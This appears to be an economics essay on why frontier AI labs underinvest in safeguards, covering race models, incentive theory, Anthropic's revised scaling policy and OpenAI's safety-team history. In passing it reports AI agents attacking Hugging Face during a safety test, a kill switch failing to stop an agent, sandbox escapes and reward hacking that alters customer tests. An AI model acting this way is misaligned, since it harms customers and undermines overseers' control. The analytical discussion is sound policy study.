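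The first of the 88 risks Anthropic listed in its prospectus was that its models may take harmful actions "that no user or third party directed", Mint reports. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares in November, and the price rose by more than 34% on the first day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. They may have trusted the company to manage the risk, or expected enough profit to make up for it, but we can't tell which from the share price.

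### Why the returns on safeguards are hard to see

An engineer who makes a model run 1% faster can measure the gain in an afternoon and convert it into dollars. If another engineer builds a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of a serious break-in from 5% to 4%, and a break-in would cost $2 billion, the safeguard is worth $20 million a year. But the lab would most likely have no break-in that year either way. Even over ten years, the chance of having none would be about 66% with the safeguard and 60% without it, so a decade without break-ins would give the company almost no evidence of whether the safeguard had helped.

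Labs can get some of this information sooner by attacking their own systems. If testers break out of the old sandbox in 8 of 20 attempts and out of the new one in 1 of 20, the new one is probably better. To put a dollar value on that improvement, someone has to estimate how often a model or a criminal will try to break out and how much damage would follow. Two reasonable managers could reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

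Credit for safeguards is also hard to divide. Suppose an attacker has to get past a classifier, a monitor and a sandbox, each of which would have stopped the attack alone. Removing any one of them would have made no difference, so a manager who asks what each team contributed could conclude that none contributed anything, although the three safeguards together prevented the loss. Credit for capability work is hard to divide too, since hundreds of people contribute to a model, but the lab at least has product sales to credit them for and can often test the model with and without a particular change.

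The returns on safeguards also arrive late. A lab that moves an engineer from its coding agent to access controls this month gives up improvements that customers could have bought this quarter. In return, it may avoid a theft two years from now, after the engineer and her manager have moved on.

A company can decide to build safeguards without proof that they will make money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. After the share listing, Dario Amodei said that the company would have to direct its talent towards checking the safety of its systems "even more so than it has already". Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for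 safety. A company has reason to emphasise safety to the public and profit to investors, so neither Amodei's remark nor the prospectus shows how Anthropic will assign its engineers.

### Can alignment work pay for itself?

Some people object that the contrast between safeguards and sales is exaggerated, because alignment work makes models more useful. Their best example is teaching models to follow instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to continue a piece of text, so someone who asked it to explain the moon landing to a child might get a list of similar requests, since such lists are common on the internet.

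*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI changed this. People wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward in further training. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, though it also had to pay the people who wrote and ranked answers.

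OpenAI soon made InstructGPT the default for its paying customers and used a similar method to train ChatGPT, which became its main source of revenue. The underlying model and the decision to offer a free chat page also contributed to that success. But few people would have paid for an assistant that answered questions with more questions, so the alignment work almost certainly earned many times what it cost.

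However, the same research found that InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked for it, so OpenAI still needed separate safeguards against misuse.

For today's agents, the argument applies to safeguards against failures that harm the customer. A company that lets an agent work on its files wants the agent to stay within its permissions, report honestly what it did, and ignore instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. Checks on training environments can also pay, because a model that has learned reward hacking may alter a customer's software tests so that a faulty program appears to work, and the customer will eventually notice.

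The argument is much weaker for misuse classifiers. A customer planning a crime does not want to be blocked, and an honest customer mostly notices a classifier when it stops a harmless request. The people it protects are usually not customers. Buyers can't see dangerous-capability tests or the sandboxes around training runs, and they have no easy way to compare one lab's with another's. Protecting a model's weights benefits the lab, because a thief could use or sell them, but it doesn't make the model more attractive to buyers.

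Even alignment work stops increasing sales when the failures it prevents are rare enough. Suppose one model would attack another company's systems once in ten million tasks and a second model never would. Almost every customer would find the two equally good and have no reason to pay more for the second.

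## Does competition between labs lead to too little spending on safeguards?

Customers won't pay to prevent a rare attack on somebody else's systems, so a lab that builds a safeguard against such an attack bears the cost itself. Economic theory predicts that even a lab without rivals would build too few of these safeguards. Whether rivals make the problem worse depends mainly on who suffers the harm and on whether safeguards slow a lab down.

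### Why a lab counts only part of the harm

A lab pays the full cost of a safeguard, but some of the harm the safeguard prevents would have fallen on others. This is why the company in the ten-engineer example stops at two safeguard engineers. Suppose a better sandbox would cost a lab $10 million in forgone capability work and prevent $50 million of harm on average. (All the figures in this part are invented.) The lab gains by building it only if more than a fifth of that harm would otherwise fall on the lab.

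A lab bears a larger share of the damage if victims sue, customers leave, or it has to halt its own work, as Anthropic did with some training after its July incidents. The share falls again for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. The shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion would bear at most a tenth of the damage from a $10 trillion disaster.

Competition can lead labs to spend too little on safeguards because an accident at one lab may turn customers and regulators against all of them. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $10 million and spares the industry a loss of $16 million. A monopolist would build it. If two equal labs share the market, each would save itself only $8 million by building the safeguard, so neither would build it. If both built it, each would spend $10 million and save $16 million, half through its own safeguard and half through its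 rival's.

A lab that moves engineers to safeguards may also release its next model later and lose customers to a competitor. The competitor gains those sales, so the industry as a whole doesn't lose them, but the lab counts its lost sales like any other cost.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of this second effect. It works as follows:

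1. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and chooses only once. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus s, wins.
3. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
4. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, or how much a team minds losing. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

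Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the chance rises to 80%. Safety falls as teams are added because a team benefits from its own caution only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more competitors.

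If μ is 2 instead, two teams choose complete safety, because their capabilities differ so much that cutting safety seldom changes who wins. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

More surprisingly, *Racing to the precipice* finds that the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about each other. Suppose two teams know both capabilities, and one leads by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower must choose a level below s − Δ. Winning at that level is better for the follower than losing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is true when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore can't set its safety level above Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. With μ and e equal to 1, the average lead is 1/3, so the average chance of disaster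 is 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know neither capability.

When e is 1, the leader can spend all of its lead on safety, but no more. For a lab with the median lead that Epoch AI found, that would be at most seven weeks of extra safety work before a release.

The results depend on some strong assumptions. In the model, one team wins everything, while real labs release new AI models every few months and regain customers they have lost. Any added safety also slows a team down, which isn't true of work such as teaching an AI model to follow instructions. And as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, a disaster reduces every team's payoff to zero. The teams therefore have their own payoffs at stake, and there are no outsiders whose losses they could ignore. Adding outsiders would make the teams' choices look worse for society.

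### How much of the danger comes from rivalry?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. This choice is closer to the one a lab makes when it assigns engineers. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

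Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They may do so because a firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning while its rivals go on creating the danger. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on which side of that critical size the market is. Ending the shortage of engineers would therefore not make AI safer in every market.

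In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the externality from the contest between labs. Gan models three labs as they move from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing to use for capability research. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn, and Gan calculates how much an extra month must reduce the hazard of catastrophe for a lab to accept it.

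With N labs, that minimum is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In Gan's example, the minimum is about 8.3% a month. The discount rate accounts for 0.25 points and competition for the prize for 7.5. The remaining 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates. A rule that set one pace for all the labs would require a reduction of only 0.25%.

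| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule disappears, but if he removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The order matters because each force strengthens the other, so he also reports the average, 65%. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

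These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of real labs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group. He then chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend half their computing on capability research, so the contest accounts for whatever part of that half the other forces do not.

Gan also fixes safety research at 5% of computing, so his main results are about speed, not spending on safeguards. When he raises safety research to 25% at every lab, the racing labs increase capability research from 50% to 75% by using computing that had served customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%, but by less than it would have if the labs had kept their old pace.

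### When rivals slow down together

Even selfish firms don't always race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only if the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

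Suppose the firms are level and their profits grow at a yearly rate of G if both race. If both slow to the pace of safety research, which moves at a fraction g of their top speed, profits grow at gG. If racing carries a constant yearly hazard λ, the firms do better by slowing down whenever λ is greater than (1 − g)G. For example, if racing would raise profits by 20% a year and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can, slowing down lowers profit growth by 10 percentage points, which is worthwhile if the yearly hazard of racing is above 10%.

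The firms may race even then. A firm that pauses while the other keeps racing loses sales and doesn't reduce the danger, which depends only on the more advanced firm. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, situations in which neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. At high risk, a firm no longer has a reason to race regardless of what the other does.

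Hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Transparency therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while it increases the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only cut safety, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival slow down and do the same.

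*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two chief executives who described this problem in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In this second model, where stopping is permanent, firms race until disaster strikes if they have too little trust in each other's rationality. They may also do so if each would learn too late that the other had stopped.

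Neither model lets a firm improve safety by assigning more engineers to it. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, so safeguard work that every lab could use might help labs sustain it.

### A market in which competition raises safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a different kind of competition, in which one AI provider sells its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for safety training, which prevents accidents without making the model less useful.

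An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. Part of its gain is their loss, so it invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Tsoy's formulas imply that, with m agencies, a cut in one agency's costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to that agency as to the industry as a whole, where γ measures how similar their services are. For five agencies and a γ of 0.5, the ratio is 2.3. At that ratio, if doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, an agency that adds to the provider's training ends up with about 53% more safety data than would maximise industry profit.

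An agency here adds safety to take customers from rivals, while a developer in the race models cuts safety for the same reason.

The provider, which corresponds to the frontier lab, may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry, because it bears none of the accident costs directly and captures only part of the benefit through its fees. Its investment rises with the number of agencies, since one improvement serves them all. But more agencies also means that each earns less profit and is willing to spend less. As their number grows, total safety investment can fall at first and rise later.

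| Model | Who competes | Who bears the harm | How they reduce risk | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | AI developers | All developers | Give up speed | More teams, less safety |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | AI developers | All developers | Move resources from speed to safety | More firms, less safety |
| Gan | AI developers | All developers | Do less capability research | More labs, more risk |
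| Fudenberg and Koh | Two AI developers | Both developers | Slow down or pause | Racing or pacing, depending on the risk |
| Tsoy | Businesses that buy one provider's model | The business that has the accident | Pay for safety training | Businesses invest more than is best for the industry; the provider may invest too little |

Tsoy's assumptions fit failures that harm the customer, such as an agent that deletes a company's files. Competition may lead to more safety work on those failures. But Tsoy's main model has only one provider and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it doesn't show that competition between labs makes them safer. The race models are a better fit for dangerous-capability tests and sandboxes around training runs, because this work can delay a release and the harm it prevents falls largely on others. None of these economists estimated a model from data on how labs divide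 their staff.

### How people behave in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and based their main analysis on 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid a larger immediate reward. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

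The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60% version had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions held. Players did not choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60% (the difference was 0.03 standard deviations), and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices. The 10% version, which the researchers added later, differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation. The regression results suggest more unsafe play in that version, but according to a figure caption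 there was less.

The title refers to patterns the researchers looked for afterwards. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, which looked at players whose own last choice was Safe, the odds were only 1.3 times as high after an opponent chose Unsafe, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

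The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker still. After both players chose Safe in a round, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also included first-round choices. A simpler analysis gave a small effect in the other direction.

The experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every player had a rival. It doesn't test the externality either, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The players risked small sums in a short game and saw every choice their opponent made. A lab has a board, safety staff, regulators and a reputation to protect, and it can rarely see how many engineers a rival has on safeguards. The results are modest evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking. Executives may do the same,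 but the size of the effect in a game is a poor guide to its size in a company.

### Anthropic's revised pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened a safety commitment and cited its competitors as a reason. Since 2023 the company had promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. This promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how Anthropic manages risks as its models improve. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, does not include it.

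Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "unilateral commitments" made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. Anthropic now commits to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if it considered itself the leader and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

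Anthropic also argued that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It added that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for.

Gan's model gives this argument partial support. If one of three labs slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the others reduce capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve. But the labs in the model are all equally careful. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, as it believes, its falling behind could cause harm that the model leaves out.

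The new condition for a delay also resembles the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which the leader pauses and the follower catches up. In the paper, a pause by the follower would achieve little because the leader creates the danger. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it is ahead, and because leads are short, it could often conclude that it isn't.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that he understood the change but found it worrying. He feared that without a fixed point at which the company must stop, danger could grow gradually without anyone raising an alarm.

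The revision is direct evidence that competition can weaken a lab's commitments, although a company may also blame its rivals for a change it wants for other reasons. It is weaker evidence about staffing, because the old promise concerned when to stop, not how many engineers to put on safeguards. The new policy also includes a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, all of which take staff time. Despite competition, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). But most such measures were voluntary, so a company could drop one it came to see as a competitive handicap, as Anthropic did.

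## How do safeguards lose out inside a company that says it wants them?

A lab can also keep its safety commitments but give too few resources to the work they require. Safeguards need engineers, computing power and time before a launch, and someone with the authority to delay the launch if the work isn't finished. In most of the cases on record, the clearest shortage was of time, computing power or authority rather than engineers.

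### Rewarding work that managers can measure

An employer can lose valuable work by rewarding other work that is easier to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers who are paid according to test scores. They may spend less time teaching creative thinking, which the tests don't capture.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee divides her time between two tasks. She is content to work up to a certain number of hours, wants extra pay beyond that, and doesn't care which task she does. The employer can measure only one of the tasks, and pays her a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on that one.

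Without a bonus, she will split her time however the employer asks. With any bonus at all, only time on the measured task earns her extra money, so she stops doing the unmeasured task. An employer who needs some of both therefore does best by paying only a fixed wage.

Suppose an engineer is content to work 40 hours a week, and the value of her work is her hours on new features multiplied by her hours on safeguards. The figures in this part are invented. On a fixed wage, she spends 20 hours on each, as her manager asks, and her work is worth 400. If the company adds a small bonus for features, she spends all 40 hours on them and none on safeguards, so her work is worth zero.

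That example is too extreme for a frontier lab, which can sell a model with weak safeguards. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for an employee who does some unmeasured work without a reward, perhaps because she thinks it matters. If the employer can measure launch work exactly and safeguard work not at all, the best bonus for an extra hour on launches is

α = B₁ − kB₂

Here B₁ is what another hour on launches is worth to the company, B₂ is what another hour on safeguards is worth, and k is how many safeguard hours the engineer drops for each extra hour on launches. Suppose B₁ is $500, B₂ is $600, and k is 0.5. The best bonus is then $200, compared with $500 if launches took no time from safeguards. If B₂ were $1,000, the best bonus would be zero. A company that ignores harm to outsiders sets B₂ lower and so chooses a larger bonus.

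Labs measure launches but leave work on safeguards largely unmeasured. An engineer who wants a promotion therefore has a reason to choose launches over safeguards, even if her manager sincerely says that both matter.

Employers know about this problem and often respond by weakening rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that McDonald's and Burger King franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, before other costs. They contrast this with managers of company-owned restaurants, who typically get no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. A bonus might lead those managers to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own.

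Stock awards at the labs may work in a similar way. An employee with shares gains from anything that makes the company more valuable, including a safeguard that prevents a costly stoppage. But one engineer rarely moves the share price, so promotions and standing among colleagues may matter more to her, and outsiders know little about how engineers at the labs earn either. Anthropic's backlog of unchecked training environments would fit the model, since a manager can count new environments more easily than prevented faults. But a shortage of people to check them would explain the backlog just as well.

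### Waiting for failures to show what is missing

Failures that happen are easier to see than failures that were prevented, so a lab can avoid part of the measurement problem by releasing a model and fixing what goes wrong. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's policy on severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its model launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and attacked this approach in the Atlantic that October.

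Robinson wrote that the approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these grow as models become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). His examples included the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He called such incidents typical of the industry, given how fast and flexibly people work (Financial Express, *'Not nearly careful enough'*).

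People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes the employee's call for labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and "careful, time-consuming planning". Extra layers can help a great deal. If a sandbox fails to stop 5% of escape attempts, and a second barrier fails independently at the same rate, only 0.25% get past both.

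One good argument for iterative deployment is that users try things no tester thought of, so some faults appear only after release. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that many safety rules in nuclear power and aviation also came from accidents. Robinson answers that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown. If so, labs can't count on learning from it afterwards.

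OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it has done both. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models while it strengthened safeguards. The pause followed a series of incidents, which is the pattern Robinson criticises, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release.

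Robinson mainly describes a shortage of time. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. Building more layers of protection would also take engineers, but he did not blame the failures on a lack of people. He may also have lacked authority. According to Tom's Hardware, he felt that he should have stayed to fight for change, but thought it nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

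He saw a dozen launches from the inside, but he is only one witness, and someone who writes safety reports doesn't necessarily see how leaders weigh a delay. He resigned after reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, but Bot Mutiny found no report of a connection.

### How much will a lab give up for safety?

Robinson wants OpenAI to give up some speed. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research uses the term "safety budget" for the amount of speed, money or other usefulness that a developer will give up for safety. In his model, the developer chooses the measures that reduce risk most for what it must give up, and stops when the budget runs out.

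Suppose a lab will accept a delay of seven days and could take these measures, whose figures are invented:

| Measure | Delay | Reduction in the chance of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Better classifier | 2 days | 4 percentage points |
| More monitoring | 5 days | 5 percentage points |
| Second sandbox | 6 days | 3 percentage points |

The lab chooses the classifier and the monitoring, which together take up the seven days and reduce the risk by 9 points. To add the second sandbox, either someone could persuade the lab to accept a 13-day delay, or engineers could find faster methods that cut the monitoring to two days and the sandbox to three, so that all the measures fit into a week. Shlegeris calls the first option a larger safety budget and the second better safety technology.

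A developer may have a small safety budget even if it cares about safety as much as its critics do. Shlegeris calls such a company a "rushed reasonable developer". It may believe, for example, that it would be disastrous if a rival a year behind caught up. In that case, capability work can increase the safety budget, because a developer that makes faster progress gains less from pushing harder and can be more careful. Shlegeris expects this effect to be weaker in practice, because rivals pick up the developer's advances through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

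Under what he calls limited political will, the developer cares less about the risk than do the people pressing it to act. It may put more weight on profit or think the danger is smaller. If it only underestimates the danger, good evidence may change its mind. Otherwise, its staff have to bargain. Valuable researchers who might quit can win concessions up to some limit on the burden to the company. If they choose the concessions themselves, they will ask for the ones that reduce risk most within that limit.

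When Anthropic weakened its pledge in February 2026, it presented itself as a rushed but reasonable developer, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace. If the company was right, its problem was a shortage of time, and safeguards that take less time would help more than trying to persuade its leaders. A critic might reply that Anthropic was protecting its sales. We would expect the same decision under either explanation, so we can't tell from the decision which is true.

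The model no longer holds when a company adopts safeguards to satisfy people who judge safety differently, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. In the example, suppose the public has read about escaping agents and demands the second sandbox. The lab spends six of its seven days on it and reduces the risk by 3 points instead of 9. More days wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the lab might spend them on something equally visible and no more useful.

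Shlegeris thinks such cases may be more important than those in which the model works. He suggests that in these cases, people who want safer AI should press for particular measures, considering how easy each is to explain, verify and win support for, and how much it would burden the company. A legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would, in theory, push companies back towards the most efficient measures. But he doubts governments will pass such a limit, and he expects any legally required risk assessments to be inaccurate.

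Shlegeris writes that staff at AI companies often complain about impractical suggestions from safety researchers. He thinks a few people inside the companies are reasonably likely to achieve an important part of the reduction in risk by building safeguards that require few resources, though he now puts more weight than before on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices.

### Testing against a deadline

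Safety testing is easy to cut short because much of it happens shortly before launch. Suppose a lab plans four weeks of tests between the end of training and the launch, and training finishes three weeks late. If the launch date stays the same, the testers have one week left, even though nobody decided that testing mattered less.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its most powerful models, down from several months. Before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, testers had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

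That reply may be true. A program can ask thousands of questions overnight that would take people weeks, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing a lab does. But a program mostly checks for dangers that someone has already thought of. A person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

The outside testers who complained in July 2026 of having days instead of weeks also had trouble using that time well. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on requests, which they quickly reach. Axios doesn't name the companies that shortened the tests, so we can't tell from the complaints whether any particular lab has become less careful.

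A limit on requests makes a short test much weaker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts and testers can make 2,000 attempts a day. They would have a 55% chance of seeing the behaviour in four days and a 98% chance in three weeks. If the lab let them make 10,500 attempts a day, they would reach 98% in four days. So testers are short of both time and computing, and a lab can make up for some of one with more of the other. Extra engineers would help mainly with work that computing can't speed up, such as understanding a strange result.

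Outside testers also lack authority. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." He thinks this is why tests are short and access is limited. A tester who insists on two more weeks may not get access to the next model.

Longer tests before release would still miss some of the danger. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety test, which shows that testing a model only just before launch can be too late.

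### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A company can try to protect safety work from deadlines by promising it resources in advance. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

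The pledge was smaller than it may sound, because it was a share of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and didn't grow with the company. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it would owe the team 20 units over four years. If it had secured 400 units in total by the end of the four years, the team's share would be 5%.

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders. In reply, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune (2025) recalled Leike's dispute with the leaders when another safety researcher left.

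Soon afterwards, the magazine reported that the team had never received the promised 20%. According to its unnamed sources, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs. People who leave a company unhappily may exaggerate, but Leike had complained publicly about the same shortage.

OpenAI had until 2027 to keep its promise, so a small share in the first year didn't technically break it. But the company dissolved the team in May 2024 and spread its members across other research groups. It could still have given those groups the rest of the promised computing for the same research, but outsiders had no way to check.

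A company can fail to keep a promise to support safeguards without deciding to break it. Suppose a safety team asks for more GPUs every month, and every month a product team has a more urgent use for them. A manager may make a defensible choice each time, but after a year the safety team has received almost nothing. Giving the safety team a fixed monthly share would prevent this, but the company would then have to refuse some urgent product requests.

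This is the clearest case of a shortage of computing. The team also apparently lacked the authority to claim the computing the company had promised it. More engineers would have made the shortage worse, because they would have shared the same GPUs.

### Reorganising safety teams

OpenAI created another safety team, Preparedness, in October 2023. It studied catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models, including hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and models that copy themselves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The newspaper connected this to a plan to drop secondary projects, and said Altman had asked staff to focus on ChatGPT and the company's central goals.

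OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson who said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior people divide the work by subject, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost their job, so the dispute is largely about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

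OpenAI was losing safety leaders in the same period. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety work, and Chloe Bakalar, the ethics chief, had both recently left. Dylan Scandinaro, the head of Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI but moved to studying AI that improves itself. Such changes can leave a company short of experienced people even if headcount stays the same.

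There are good reasons to divide safety work by subject. A biologist can judge a test for dangerous biology better than a general safety researcher can, and a safety engineer who works alongside the people building a system can correct a problem before it becomes hard to fix. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also supports giving each task a single owner. When two employees share a task, the employer has to tie the pay of both to a result that depends partly on luck, and compensate both for the risk.

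Some dangers, though, don't belong to a single subject. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents coordinated and broke into another company's systems. A cybersecurity specialist might study the break-in and a specialist in self-improving AI might study how the agents worked together, while each assumes the other is responsible for containing the agents. Constantin mainly worries that no single team now sees all the dangers together. A shared head of safety should help if she has enough staff of her own to look across the subjects.

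The other work that the specialists' teams have to do also matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the hardest-to-measure tasks to one employee and the easiest-to-measure tasks to another. The employer can then strongly reward the easily measured tasks without drawing anyone away from the others. By this reasoning, safety specialists are better off in a biosecurity team with no products to launch than in a product team with a deadline. Infobae mentions specialised cybersecurity and biosecurity teams among the teams that took over the work, so OpenAI may have kept the two kinds of task apart.

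However, a lab can't always separate safeguard work from capability work. The engineer who makes a model run faster may be the only person who knows how to fit a classifier into the same system.

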